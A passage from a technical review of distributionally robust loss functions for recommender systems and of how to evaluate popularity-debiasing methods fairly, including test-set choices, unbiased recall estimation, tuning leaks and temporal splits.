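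   worst-case average = τ · ln Σ_j p_j e^(s_j/τ) + τη

The first term is the log-sum-exp term of the softmax loss, with τ as its temperature. For a given τ, the second term is constant, so dividing the whole loss by τ gives the softmax loss up to a constant, except that the denominator omits the clicked item's score. This omission has little effect when there are many unclicked items.

Suppose a user has three unclicked items with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Their plain average is 0.33.

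| Temperature | Weight on 0.8 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0 | Worst-case average | Radius η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 22% | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.80 | 1.08 |

A lower temperature means a larger radius. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, proves that each radius corresponds to exactly one temperature, as long as the scores differ and the radius is small enough that the adversary cannot put all the weight on the top item. With three equally weighted items, the radius must be below ln 3, or about 1.10.

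### A fixed temperature is not a fixed radius

In practice, people fix the temperature, so the radius depends on the scores. Only the ratio of score to temperature affects the weights, so a user whose unclicked items score 0.4, 0.1 and 0 gets the same weights at temperature 0.5 as the user in the table gets at temperature 1. When both users have temperature 0.5, the first user's radius is 0.06 and the table user's is 0.24. The radius also changes as training spreads the scores out. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same mathematics for language models, therefore treats a fixed temperature as an approximation to a fixed radius.

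Wu and colleagues give an approximate conversion:

τ ≈ √( variance of the unclicked scores / 2η )

In the Yelp2018 experiments, the best temperature rose from 0.10 to 0.12 as more items the user had clicked were mixed in with the unclicked ones. The best radius also grew with this contamination, which by itself should have lowered the best temperature, but the contaminated scores had a larger variance, which raises the temperature for any given radius.

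The conversion fails at low temperatures. In the three-item example, the variance is 0.116, so the formula gives a radius of 0.058 at temperature 1, close to the true 0.062. At temperature 0.1 it gives 5.8, but a radius above 1.10 is meaningless in this example.

### Why the loss restrains popular items

Expanding the log-sum-exp term to second order in 1/τ gives

τ · ln(average of e^(s/τ)) ≈ average score + variance of scores / (2τ)

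The softmax loss penalises the variance of the model's scores for items a user has not clicked. Most users have not clicked a given popular item, but a model with popularity bias scores it highly for nearly all of them. This increases the variance and therefore the penalty.

Wu and colleagues tested this by dividing the items of Yelp2018 into ten groups by popularity. The softmax loss ranked the unpopular groups better than BPR and two other common losses did. When they removed the variance penalty, accuracy rose for the most popular groups and fell sharply for the unpopular half.

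The penalty limits the effect of popularity without removing it, since the best possible score still includes Cheng's ln p(i) term. It also shrinks differences in scores that come from a user's strong likes and dislikes, not just those that come from popularity.

The expansion is accurate only when the temperature is large compared with the spread of the scores. In the example, it gives 0.391 at temperature 1, where the exact value is 0.394. At temperature 0.1, it gives 0.91, which is more than the highest score in the list, while the exact value is 0.69. Below a temperature of about 0.2, where recommenders often work best, it is safer to think of the loss as concentrating on the few highest-scoring unclicked items.

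### BC loss: a margin for clicks that popularity does not explain

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups modified the softmax loss. *Incorporating Bias-aware Margins into Contrastive Loss for Collaborative Filtering* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced BC loss, which changes only the clicked item's score and makes the task harder for clicks that popularity predicts poorly. The method first trains a model on popularity alone, as PopGo later did, to get an angle for each user-item pair. This angle is small when popularity alone predicts the click. BC loss adds it to the angle between the user's and clicked item's vectors before taking the cosine.

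Suppose a user's vector is 60° from those of two films she clicked, a hit and a niche film, so both have a cosine of 0.5. The popularity model gives the hit an angle of 10° and the niche film 60°. BC loss adds these to the original 60°, which lowers the hit's score to cos 70° = 0.34 and the niche film's to cos 120° = −0.5. With one unclicked item at 0.3 and a temperature of 0.1, the plain softmax loss is 0.13 for either film. BC loss is 0.50 for the hit and 8.0 for the niche film, so the niche film's vector moves much closer to the user's. Because the margin is added to the angle, it still lowers the score when the cosine is negative, whereas PopGo's multiplicative discount raises it.

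On the Tencent video data, BC loss raised the Recall@20 of matrix factorisation from 0.0052 to 0.0087 on a test set with clicks spread evenly over items, and from 0.0982 to 0.1298 on a test set as skewed as the training data. An inverse propensity method reached 0.0075 on the even test set but fell to 0.0686 on the skewed one. On Douban Movie, split by date, BC loss scored 0.0324 and matrix factorisation 0.0294. Every other debiasing method scored lower than matrix factorisation.

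These comparisons omit the plain softmax loss, although BC loss outperformed both softmax and a version with the same margin for every click in a smaller test on Tencent. Later LightGCN experiments in the study that introduced AdvInfoNCE show the margin's effect more clearly. Compared with softmax, BC loss changed Recall@20 by between −0.1% and +1.6% on three datasets with unbiased test data, and raised it by 4% to 10% on three shifted versions of Tencent.

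### BSL: the same structure for clicked items

Clicks can mislead too, for example when a title is clickbait. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the clicked items a log-sum-exp term of their own, with a separate temperature:

BSL = −τ₁ · ln(average of e^(s/τ₁) over clicked items) + τ₂ · ln(average of e^(s/τ₂) over unclicked items)

They present this as robustness on both sides, but the minus sign reverses the meaning of the first term. A clicked item with a high score has a low loss, so the term gives the most weight to clicks the model already predicts well. If two clicked items score 0.8 and 0.2 and τ₁ is 0.5, their weights are 77% and 23%. The term therefore optimizes for the best case within a radius instead of the worst. This makes sense as a defence against accidental clicks, but it also discounts a sincere click on a niche film whose score is still low.

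With matrix factorisation, BSL raised Recall@20 over softmax from 0.1760 to 0.1882 on Gowalla and from 0.0718 to 0.0725 on Yelp2018. The splits were random, so these gains were measured without a distribution shift. The softmax baseline was probably weak, because the temperature search started at 0.05 and rose in steps of 0.10, so it skipped 0.10, the value that worked best in the paper's experiments on contaminated data. When a later study tuned both losses more carefully, softmax reached 0.2064 on Gowalla and BSL 0.2071.

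If a training step averages over a single clicked item, τ₁ cancels out and BSL reduces to the softmax loss, so anyone who runs BSL should check the code against the formula.

### AdvInfoNCE: an adversary that learns

The adversary's weights in the softmax loss are given by a formula. In *Empowering Collaborative Filtering with Principled Adversarial Contrastive Loss*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) added a second adversary whose weights are learned in training. Their AdvInfoNCE loss gives each unclicked item j a hardness δ_j and multiplies the item's term in the softmax denominator by e^(δ_j). Training alternates between adjusting the hardness to raise the loss and adjusting the recommender to lower it. The researchers prove that this is DRO over the probabilities with which unclicked items are sampled for training. For example, if two items are sampled with probabilities of 75% and 25%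 instead of 50% each, their multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5.

They intended positive hardness to mark items the user would reject, and negative hardness to mark items the user might like but has not seen. The adversary has no information to distinguish the two. In the Tencent experiments, it gave popular items more weight and unpopular ones less, so in effect it learned a popularity correction much like sampling unclicked items from other users' clicks.

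With LightGCN, AdvInfoNCE raised Recall@20 over softmax by 9.9% on KuaiRec, 3.5% on Yahoo!R3 and 5.8% on Coat. On three Tencent test sets with increasingly even clicks, its lead grew from 10.0% to 21.9%. The number of epochs in which the adversary trains sets the radius and needs tuning for each dataset. More adversarial epochs improved accuracy on the shifted tests, but too many reduced it on validation data that resembled the training data.

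### PSL: robustness to shift against robustness to noise

Wu and colleagues concluded that the softmax loss is robust to false negatives, items the user would like but has not clicked. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *PSL*. A false negative tends to resemble the user's other choices, so it gets a high score, and the worst-case distribution gives high-scoring items the most weight. If the item at 0.8 in the example is her undiscovered favourite film, then at temperature 0.1 nearly all the training weight goes to lowering its score.

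Their argument is stronger because cleaning the data would reduce the weight on false negatives, while the adversary raises it. The bound on the loss still holds if the clean distribution lies within the radius, but training focuses on examples that the clean data would not contain.

PSL keeps the DRO structure but makes the weights on unclicked items grow more slowly with their scores. Let d be half the cosine of an unclicked item minus half the cosine of the clicked one. The softmax loss sums e^(d/τ) over the unclicked items. PSL replaces e^d with a function that rises less steeply, such as 1 + d, and still raises the result to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.2, an unclicked item whose cosine exceeds the clicked item's by 0.5 has 3.5 times the gradient weight of an unclicked item that ties with the clicked one under softmax, and 2.4 times under PSL with 1 + d. Yang and colleagues prove that PSL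 is equivalent to KL-constrained DRO applied to a BPR-type loss, and that with suitable functions it tracks NDCG more closely than softmax does.

They tested five losses with matrix factorisation on test data spread evenly over items. Recall@20 was:

| Loss | Amazon-CD | Amazon-Electronic | Gowalla | Yelp2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.0518 | 0.0132 | 0.0382 | 0.0118 |
| Softmax | 0.1184 | 0.0230 | 0.1006 | 0.0349 |
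| AdvInfoNCE | 0.1189 | 0.0228 | 0.0927 | 0.0348 |
| BSL | 0.1184 | 0.0231 | 0.1006 | 0.0351 |
| PSL (1 + d) | 0.1203 | 0.0241 | 0.1014 | 0.0358 |

Moving from BPR to softmax raised recall by between 74% and 196%. PSL then added 1% to 5%, while AdvInfoNCE and BSL added almost nothing or lowered it. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains of these earlier variants to their own careful tuning of softmax. The large gain from BPR to softmax is not due to DRO alone, because the switch usually also brings cosine scores and many more unclicked items per click.

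PSL's advantage over softmax was larger on noisy data. When training drew known false negatives as unclicked items with probability up to 0.5, both losses became less accurate, but PSL's lead in NDCG@20 grew to more than 10%. AdvInfoNCE lost accuracy about as fast as softmax or faster.

### Robust graph recommenders: DR-GNN and DRGO

DRO can also be applied to LightGCN's averaging over the graph. DR-GNN, the method in *Distributionally Robust Graph-based Recommendation System* (2024), treats this averaging as a penalty on differences between neighbours and takes the worst case of that penalty within a KL constraint. The constraint only allows reweighting of links in the log, so DR-GNN also perturbs the graph slightly to widen the range of distributions it considers.

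Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model*, measured how noise affects distributionally robust optimization (DRO). They divided Yelp2018 users into an active group and a less active one, then added a group of random interactions. During training, a DRO version of LightGCN gradually shifted weight towards the random group. When noise exceeded 20% of the data, the DRO version did worse than ordinary LightGCN.

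Their own method, DRGO, has four parts:

1. An autoencoder compresses the graph into vectors, and a diffusion model cleans them, which is meant to remove noise from the log.
2. The centre of the uncertainty set is not the whole log but the 10% of users and items with the highest betweenness centrality, meaning those that lie on the most shortest paths through the graph. The reasoning is that well-connected users and items influence what others do later.
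3. Clustering divides the users into groups, and the adversary weights the groups. Five groups worked best, because fewer gave a poor choice of worst cases and more led to overfitting.
4. An entropy term in the objective favours even weights, so that no single group, such as a noisy one, can take over.

DRGO also replaces the KL divergence with the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when two distributions have no items in common. However, the objective still consists of weighted losses on groups of existing users, so the model never trains on users or items missing from the log.

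Recall@20 under the three kinds of shift was:

| Model | Food (temporal) | KuaiRec (exposure) | Yelp2018 (popularity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0404 | 0.1120 | 0.0035 |
| DR-GNN | 0.0436 | 0.1266 | 0.0076 |
| DRGO | 0.0497 | 0.1970 | 0.0168 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that invariant learning methods perform worse because they need reliable environment labels. On Yelp2018, however, InvPref was the best competitor and scored 0.0108, well ahead of DR-GNN.

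It is hard to tell how much of DRGO's gain comes from DRO, because no ablation removed the worst-case weighting. Removing the diffusion model, the entropy term, or the user and item features gave a Recall@20 on Yelp2018 of 0.0140, 0.0141 and 0.0151 respectively, all at least four times LightGCN's score. DRGO's results on unshifted Food data also look wrong, because its Recall@10 (0.0530) is higher than its Recall@20 (0.0524), and under the usual definition recall cannot fall as the list gets longer.

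### Correcting for false negatives in 2026

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, changed the loss in two ways to deal with false negatives. The correction treats a random unclicked item as a mixture. With probability π, the user would like it, and otherwise she would not. If the average of e^(d/τ) is A over random items and C over items she has clicked, the average over items she really would not want is

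(A − π · C) / (1 − π)

With A = 2, C = 21 and π = 0.05, this is (2 − 1.05)/0.95 = 1. Five per cent of the items account for about half of the total, and the correction removes their share without identifying them. The correction assumes that the items a user has clicked resemble those she would like but has not seen, which exposure bias makes doubtful.

The weighting multiplies each unclicked item's term by e^(−βd), so items that the model confidently ranks below the clicked one count for more and high-scoring ones count for less. This opposes the adversary in DRO. If the loss used the exponential, the two factors would combine into e^((1/τ − β)d), which is the softmax loss at a higher temperature (0.125 when τ = 0.1 and β = 2). Yin and colleagues use PSL's 1 + d instead, so the combined term has a new form, but the weighting still moves the loss away from the worst case.

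NDCG@20 with LightGCN was:

| Loss | Health | Electronic | Gowalla | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.1235 | 0.0526 | 0.1628 | 0.1220 |
| PSL | 0.1270 | 0.0536 | 0.1648 | 0.1233 |
| Correction only | 0.1243 | 0.0529 | 0.1632 | 0.1225 |
| Weighting only | 0.1279 | 0.0553 | 0.1657 | 0.1261 |
| Both | 0.1454 | 0.0633 | 0.1783 | 0.1306 |

The correction alone improves on softmax by less than 1% and the weighting alone by 2% to 5%, but together they improve on it by 7% to 20%. Yin and colleagues do not explain why the combination gains so much more than the parts, so a replication should start with this comparison. The splits are random, so the results concern noise in the log rather than a change in conditions.

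Another weakness of the softmax loss is that it rewards a good order over the whole catalogue, although users see only the top K items. *Talos* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) learns a threshold for each user, the score of their K-th ranked item, and maximises the share of clicked items among all items above it. Zhang and colleagues prove that their smooth version of this objective is also a form of DRO, with a single temperature to tune.

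### What the guarantee covers

The proof for the softmax loss bounds the average score of a user's unclicked items under any reweighting within the radius. But popularity shift changes which items people click, and the loss takes no worst case over clicked items. The variance penalty may still improve accuracy on popularity-shifted tests, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A method can instead optimize for the worst case over a set of interaction distributions, and the result then depends on which distribution the set is centred on. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure*, centred it on the old recommender's exposure choices. They trained a simulator of those choices on logs of what users saw, and penalized items with high exposure so that the model would not mistake exposure for preference.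 This approach assumes that people's true preferences lie near what the old system showed them. For users whose interests the old system missed, the true distribution may lie outside the set at any reasonable radius.

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists limits of distributionally robust training, including mismatch between the uncertainty set and the real shift, amplification of mislabelled negatives, and unstable estimates from small batches.

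Invariant learning makes a different promise, and the earlier example with two signals shows the contrast. In the pooled training data, taste is correct for 75% of pairs and popularity for 85%. To make popularity useless, an adversary has to lower its accuracy to 50%, at a cost in KL divergence of

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.85) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.15) = 0.34

A distribution in which taste is useless lies at a KL distance of only 0.14 from the training data, because taste was the weaker signal. Any radius large enough to protect the model when popularity stops being predictive therefore also includes distributions in which taste predicts nothing. A KL limit gives the model no reason to drop popularity and keep taste. The test data in that example, where popularity is correct only 10% of the time, lies at a distance of 1.40.

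An invariant model that uses taste alone has the same loss however far popularity shifts, so its guarantee is not limited to shifts within a radius. If people's tastes change, that guarantee fails, while the distributionally robust optimization (DRO) bound still holds if the change stays within its radius. DRO is thus better suited to moderate changes of unknown kind, and invariant learning to large changes in a factor that already varied in the logged data.

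DRO's radius still needs tuning, usually by trying several temperatures on validation data. For BC loss on Tencent, the best temperature was 0.05 on the even test and 0.07 on the skewed one, so choosing it on ordinary validation data would have hurt performance little. AdvInfoNCE was more sensitive, because the best amount of adversarial training was higher on its shifted tests than on its validation data. An operator can also compute the radius that a temperature τ implies for each user, which is the weighted average of the scores s divided by τ, minus ln(average of e^(s/τ)). If the radius is close to the logarithm of the number of unclicked items in the sample, the loss puts nearly all its weight on one unclicked item per user, which may well be an item the user would like.

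## Testing whether a method helped

A fair test compares a corrected model with its own backbone, gives both the same loss and the same amount of tuning, and scores them on data that differ from the log in the way the operator expects. Small departures can reverse the result. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, reran three studies that had disagreed about popularity bias in film, music and book recommendations, and traced much of the disagreement to the testing procedure. Some algorithms, trained on the same data, showed popularity bias under one procedure but not under another.

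### What each test set can show

Ordinary splits favour models that recommend popular items, as *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) points out, so researchers also use other kinds of test data:

| Test data | What they contain | What they can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!R3 | 5,400 people's ratings of 10 random songs each, from 1,000 | Taste, free of the old recommender's choices | Change over time, since there are no dates |
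| Coat | 290 shoppers' ratings of 16 random coats each, from 300 | The same | Small differences between methods |
| KuaiRand | 1.19 million random views by 27,285 users, from 7,583 videos | Behaviour in a live feed | Accuracy over the app's full catalogue |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 users' responses to nearly all of 3,327 videos | Exact recall for lists of any length | Accuracy for less active users and obscure videos |
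| Time split | The latest part of any dated log | Accuracy after a real change | Responses to items the service did not show |
| Near-uniform resplit | A sample of the log with about the same number of clicks per item | How far a model relies on popularity | Whether that popularity reflected exposure or appeal |

The random ratings in Yahoo!R3 come from a survey, so they record what people thought of a song when asked, which may differ from what they would choose to play. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected responses during ordinary use of the video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app replaced one video in some of its recommendation lists with a video drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 7,583, without users knowing. Each user saw about 43 random videos on average, and the log recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time. The pool is a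 tiny part of the catalogue, since the same users saw 32 million different videos in a month.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, collected nearly complete feedback from users of the same app. They chose users and videos that already overlapped heavily, then spent 15 days inserting the missing videos into those users' feeds. The resulting data cover 99.6% of the user-video pairs, and the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain video authors. A video counts as liked if the user's total viewing time exceeds twice its length. They acknowledge that choosing for density introduces popularity bias. KuaiRec's training log covers 10,728 videos, but only 3,327 have full feedback, so *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) ranks only those 3,327. Any other video in a list would count as a miss even if the user liked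 it.

The full matrix was also used to check how well sparse random data replace it. Gao, Chen and colleagues hid parts of it at random and re-evaluated several conversational recommenders, which ask users questions before suggesting anything. The methods ranked differently by performance depending on the share of data left, even though the remaining data were an unbiased sample. Filling the gaps with predicted responses helped only in some cases.

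### Why near-uniform resplits reward any popularity penalty

Many debiasing papers have no random data and build a flat test set, with the same number of clicks per item, from an ordinary log. For Amazon Books, Zhu and colleagues held back 10 clicks per item for testing and 5 for validation. The least-clicked items had 20 clicks, which left 5 for training, while the most-clicked item kept 1,170 of its 1,185. The most-clicked item had 59 times as many clicks as the least-clicked items in the log and 234 times as many in the training data, so the split made the skew about four times as large.

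Cheng's formula shows which score does best on such a test. The best softmax score for the training data is match + ln p(i) + a constant for each user. In the test set, every item has the same share of clicks, and those clicks are a random sample of the item's own clicks, so the kind of user who chooses each item has not changed. The best test score is therefore the match alone, which a method can get by subtracting ln p(i) from an ordinary softmax score, without any information about why items became popular.

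The results fit this reasoning. On the flat Yelp2018 test by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, a list of the most popular items had a Recall@20 of 0.0003, compared with 0.0064 for matrix factorisation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, TTEN, whose only change is to normalise the item vectors at ranking time, beat DICE and MACR on all six datasets. Popularity affects the length of the item vectors during training, and normalising removes that effect.

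A flat resplit also imitates random exposure poorly. Like frequency weights, it gives a good film and a dull one the same number of clicks, so a model doesn't score any higher for having learned the difference in quality.

### Recall@5 among ten songs

Randomly exposed data avoid that problem, but researchers often compute misleading scores from them. They usually rank only the items that a user was shown at random and compute recall on that short list. In *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) worked out what this recall measures.

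Let N be the number of items in the catalogue and n the number that a user saw at random. If a model orders items without any skill, a liked item is equally likely to land in any position. It reaches the top K of the catalogue with probability K/N, and the top k of the short list with probability k/n. These are also the expected values of recall, and they are equal when

K/N = k/n, or K = (N/n) · k

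On Yahoo!R3, the short list has n = 10 items and the catalogue has N = 1,000, so Recall@5 on the short list corresponds to Recall@500 over the catalogue. Recall@5 corresponds to about Recall@94 on Coat and about Recall@870 on KuaiRand.

The proof averages over all possible rankings, so it does not describe any particular model. Following a single liked song through the test shows that the conclusion still holds. The song counts as a hit if no more than four of the other nine random songs rank above it, and the chance of that depends on its position in the full ranking:

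| Position among 1,000 songs | 5 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit among ten | 100% | 99.9% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

The score gives practically the same credit to a song in fifth place as to one in hundredth place, although a listener who sees five recommendations would find only the song in fifth. It mainly measures whether the model puts liked songs in the top half of the catalogue, and a random order scores 0.5. Bai and colleagues report Recall@5 between 0.76 and 0.82 for every method they tried on Yahoo!R3, which is only possible when the lists being ranked are short.

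Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect on KuaiRec. They trained many versions of AutoDebias, a method that learns how to correct the log from a small random sample, and compared short-list Recall@5 with full-data Recall@K. The correlation was above 0.9 when K was over 100, and below 0.6 when K was under 10. Because all the models came from one method, the experiment is direct evidence that the usual scheme is a bad guide for tuning, but weaker evidence about comparisons between methods, which the re-evaluation below tests.

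A related problem arises when researchers save time by ranking each test item against only a random sample of other items. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) cites work from 2020 showing that recall on such a sample matches recall over the full catalogue at a different cutoff. It adds that corrections still fail to recover the top few positions accurately.

### An unbiased estimate of recall

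Wang and colleagues' remedy is to rank the whole catalogue and use the random feedback only to check where liked items landed. For each user:

1. Compute the model's score for all N candidate items.
2. Sort the items from highest to lowest score.
3. Mark the items that have random feedback as liked or not liked, and leave the rest unmarked.
4. Find the score of the item in position K + 1, which serves as the threshold.
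5. Count the liked items in the random sample, and count how many of them score above the threshold. Divide the second number by the first.

The average of recall over users estimates Recall@K on the full data. Recall is undefined for users with no liked item in the sample, so the average excludes them.

The estimate is unbiased because a random sample of items contains a random sample of the liked ones. Suppose a listener would like 80 of the 1,000 songs and the model puts 8 of those in its top 20, so her true Recall@20 is 0.10. If her ten random songs include exactly one that she likes, that song is equally likely to be any of the 80, so it is in the top 20 with probability 8/80, or 0.10. Her own score will be 0 or 1, but the average over many such users will be close to 0.10.

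This procedure gives the same number as a Recall@K that ranks the full catalogue and treats the liked random items as held-back clicks, so studies that already rank everything don't have the short-list problem. The InvCF results on Yahoo!R3 must come from full ranking, because their Recall@20 is 0.1, and Recall@20 on a list of ten songs is always 1.

The proof covers recall but not NDCG. NDCG divides by the best possible total, which depends on how many items a user likes in the whole catalogue, up to K. If a user likes 20 songs in the catalogue but only one is in the sample, the sample gives a best total of 1.00, while the correct total for K = 20 is about 7.04.

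### The re-evaluation

Wang and colleagues applied both schemes to five models with matrix factorisation as the backbone. DNS is a negative sampling method that trains on hard negatives and makes no attempt to correct for exposure. All figures are Recall@5:

| Model | KuaiRec, full data | KuaiRec, unbiased estimate | KuaiRec, short lists | Yahoo!R3, unbiased estimate | Yahoo!R3, short lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
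| Matrix factorisation | 0.0257 | 0.0267 | 0.4859 | 0.0131 | 0.7085 |
| IPS | 0.0266 | 0.0273 | 0.4889 | 0.0095 | 0.6572 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0262 | 0.0267 | 0.4849 | 0.0075 | 0.7195 |
| AutoDebias | 0.0317 | 0.0323 | 0.5181 | 0.0550 | 0.8085 |
| DNS | 0.0237 | 0.0245 | 0.5288 | 0.0490 | 0.8330 |

On KuaiRec, DNS ranks first under the usual evaluation scheme but last on the full data, below plain matrix factorisation. The unbiased estimate matches the full-data ranking, except that it ties matrix factorisation with the doubly robust method. It is too high by 0.0005 to 0.0010 for all five models. A single random sample shared by all five would shift their estimates in the same direction, so these errors do not contradict the proof that the estimate is unbiased.

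For KuaiRec, the paper lists 1,934,404 training interactions and 2,742,166 test interactions, which add up to exactly the 4,676,570 in the fully exposed matrix. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to have trained on part of that matrix and tested on the remaining 59%, so their "full data" would not be the full matrix. If the training part was skewed towards popular videos, the test part is skewed towards less popular ones.

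On Yahoo!R3, both propensity methods score below matrix factorisation. The doubly robust method, which the usual scheme had placed above matrix factorisation, scores 0.0075, not far above the 0.005 expected from a random order. These estimates are noisy, and there is no full matrix to check them against. If 8% of the random ratings are likes, as Pan and colleagues found, at most about 3,000 users have a liked song in the sample, and a recall near 0.013 has a standard error of about 0.002. The gap between matrix factorisation and IPS (0.0036) could be chance. The gap between matrix factorisation and the doubly robust method (0.0056) is somewhat less likely to be chance, and the leads of AutoDebias and DNS are far too large to be.

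However, AutoDebias had better information than matrix factorisation because it trained on randomly exposed data. *AutoDebias* (2021) proves that the method finds a nearly optimal correction if it has enough such data. The method's lead over matrix factorisation therefore partly reflects the value of a random sample, and an operator without one cannot expect the same gain.

### Choosing settings without seeing the answer

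Nearly every correction has a setting for its strength, such as c in MACR or the temperature in the softmax loss, and researchers choose it on validation data. If the validation data have the same distribution as the shifted test data, researchers can learn from them how strong the correction should be. *A Survey on Data-Centric Recommender Systems* (2024) warns of this leak in popularity resplits. Zhu and colleagues made their validation set as flat as their test set. In the PopGo study, Zhang, Ma and colleagues avoided the leak by splitting each log into a flat test set and training, validation and ordinary test sets that keep the log's skew. *Popularity-Aware Alignment and Contrast for Mitigating Popularity Bias* (2024) likewise pairs a flat test set with randomly drawn validation data.

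Even a method described as unsupervised can have its settings chosen on random ratings, a leak that is easy to miss. Bai and colleagues train KD-Debias and InvPref on the biased log alone, but they choose every method's settings on 5% of the random ratings. They test on 90% and use the remaining 5% to train the methods that require random ratings. On Yahoo!R3, 5% is about 2,700 ratings, which a new service would have to collect first. On Coat it is about 230 ratings from 290 people, which is very little for choosing among the 25 combinations of vector length and learning rate that they list, even before counting settings specific to each method.

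In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers to measure how much tuning on test data distorts results. For each model they tried 30 random settings and picked the best one twice, first by validation accuracy and then by test accuracy. Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than other sources of noise, such as the choice of data split. The ranking of the models hardly changed when all were tuned the same way, but comparing a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data was unfair.

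This reassurance probably does not extend to shifted recommendation tests. In the classification experiments, validation and test data came from the same distribution, so tuning on the test set could exploit only accidental differences. Tuning on a flat test set also exposes the direction and size of the shift. Methods with a popularity setting can use that information but plain matrix factorisation cannot, so equal tuning still favours the corrected models. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues more generally that choosing a model on the test data defeats the purpose of such a benchmark, in its case one for answering questions about images, which is to simulate an unknown test distribution.

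Choosing settings only on ordinary validation data tends to favour weak corrections, as it did with InvCF's penalties on the Tencent data. As a compromise, *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real distribution shifts, uses validation data that are also shifted but usually come from different sources than the test data, such as another set of hospitals. Settings chosen this way did as well as or slightly better than settings chosen on unshifted data. A similar test for a recommender would train on data up to June, validate on July and test on August. The July data show how a typical month's drift affects the recommender without revealing August's drift.

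### Keeping the future out of the training data

A dated log makes that kind of test possible, but only if all the training data come before the test data. A common split, leave-one-out, holds back each user's last interaction for testing. If a user's last click was on a film in March, the training data still contain other people's clicks from April and May, so the model can learn that the film was about to become a hit. *Time to Split* (2025) recommends setting a single cutoff date for all users and training only on interactions before it.

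*SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures such leaks. With leave-one-out on the shopping log Diginetica, the training and test periods overlapped completely, and leakage affected 89% of the test items. Popularity methods are especially vulnerable because an item's click count over the whole log includes future clicks, so any count used by PDA, InvCF or PopGo has to stop at the cutoff. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) adds that the candidate list should also include only items that existed at the time of the recommendation.

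A global cutoff can still produce an unusual test set. Volodkevich and colleagues held back the latest 10% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M and found that they covered nearly 76% of the dataset's time span, because most people had rated their films early on. This split tests how a model handles drift over years rather than how well it recommends films for the next month. On Diginetica, 34% of the test interactions involved items missing from the training data, and the share rose from about 20% to 40% over the test period. A model that represents items only by their IDs learns nothing about items missing from training, so its scores on old and new items should be reported separately.

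A single cutoff also gives only one example of a shift. *RecNextEval* (2026) divides the timeline into windows, trains on the first and tests on the next, then adds that window to the training data and repeats. Averaging over windows shows whether a gain recurs or came from one unusual month. Even so, a time split measures only how well a model predicts users' behaviour towards the items the service chose to show them.

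A short label such as "80/10/10 temporal split" does not specify these details. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) examined 517 papers and found that similar labels can refer to different test conditions. Publishing the list of interactions in each part of the split is safer than describing the split.

### Seeds and sampling error

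Training starts from random numbers, so the same method gives a slightly different score on each run. Over 20 runs on Yahoo!R3, Bai and colleagues found that the standard deviation of AutoDebias's score was 13 times that of matrix factorisation's. If the standard deviations were 0.013 and 0.001, reporting the best of five runs would raise AutoDebias's score by about 0.015 on average and matrix factorisation's by about 0.001. Reporting each method's best run therefore favours unstable methods.

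Zhu and colleagues used five runs per method and a t-test, which guards against this. But repeated runs on one test set measure only the variation in training, not how much the result depends on which users are in the test set. With 290 shoppers or one liked song per listener, that dependence can be larger than the training variation. Resampling the test users with replacement a few thousand times, and recomputing the difference between two models each time, gives a range for that difference.

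Fregonara and colleagues compare two methods over 30 paired runs. Each run draws a new data split, new settings and new starting values, and both methods use the same draw. The result is a probability that one method beats the other, with a tie counting as half a win. A method that wins 16 of the 30 runs has not been shown to be better, however large the gap in average scores.

### Reporting accuracy with and without the shift

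A score on shifted data alone cannot show whether a model is better overall or has traded accuracy on popular items for accuracy on rare ones. When introducing BC loss, Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the same trained models on one test set with flat item popularity and another with skewed popularity. Most debiasing methods did better than the uncorrected backbones on the flat set but much worse on the skewed set, where those backbones were the strongest baselines.

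The scores on skewed and flat data should stay separate. LightGCN's Recall@20 on Yelp2018 was almost 14 times as high on skewed data as on flat data, so an average of the two would barely change if a method doubled the flat score. A gain on both is the best sign that a method helped, but it may come from a better loss or temperature, so the backbone needs the same loss and temperature before the gain can be attributed to the correction.

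### A checklist

1. Write down the expected shift before choosing any data, and measure it in the test set against a random split.
2. If the service can show random items, do so for a small share of views and record the dates. If it cannot, split by date, and use a flat resplit only as a stress test.
3. Cut the log at one date for all users, and compute popularity counts and candidate lists from before that date.
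4. Use the same backbone, loss and number of tuning trials for the baseline and the corrected model.
5. Include a tuned softmax model, a list of the most popular items, and a simple popularity penalty among the baselines.
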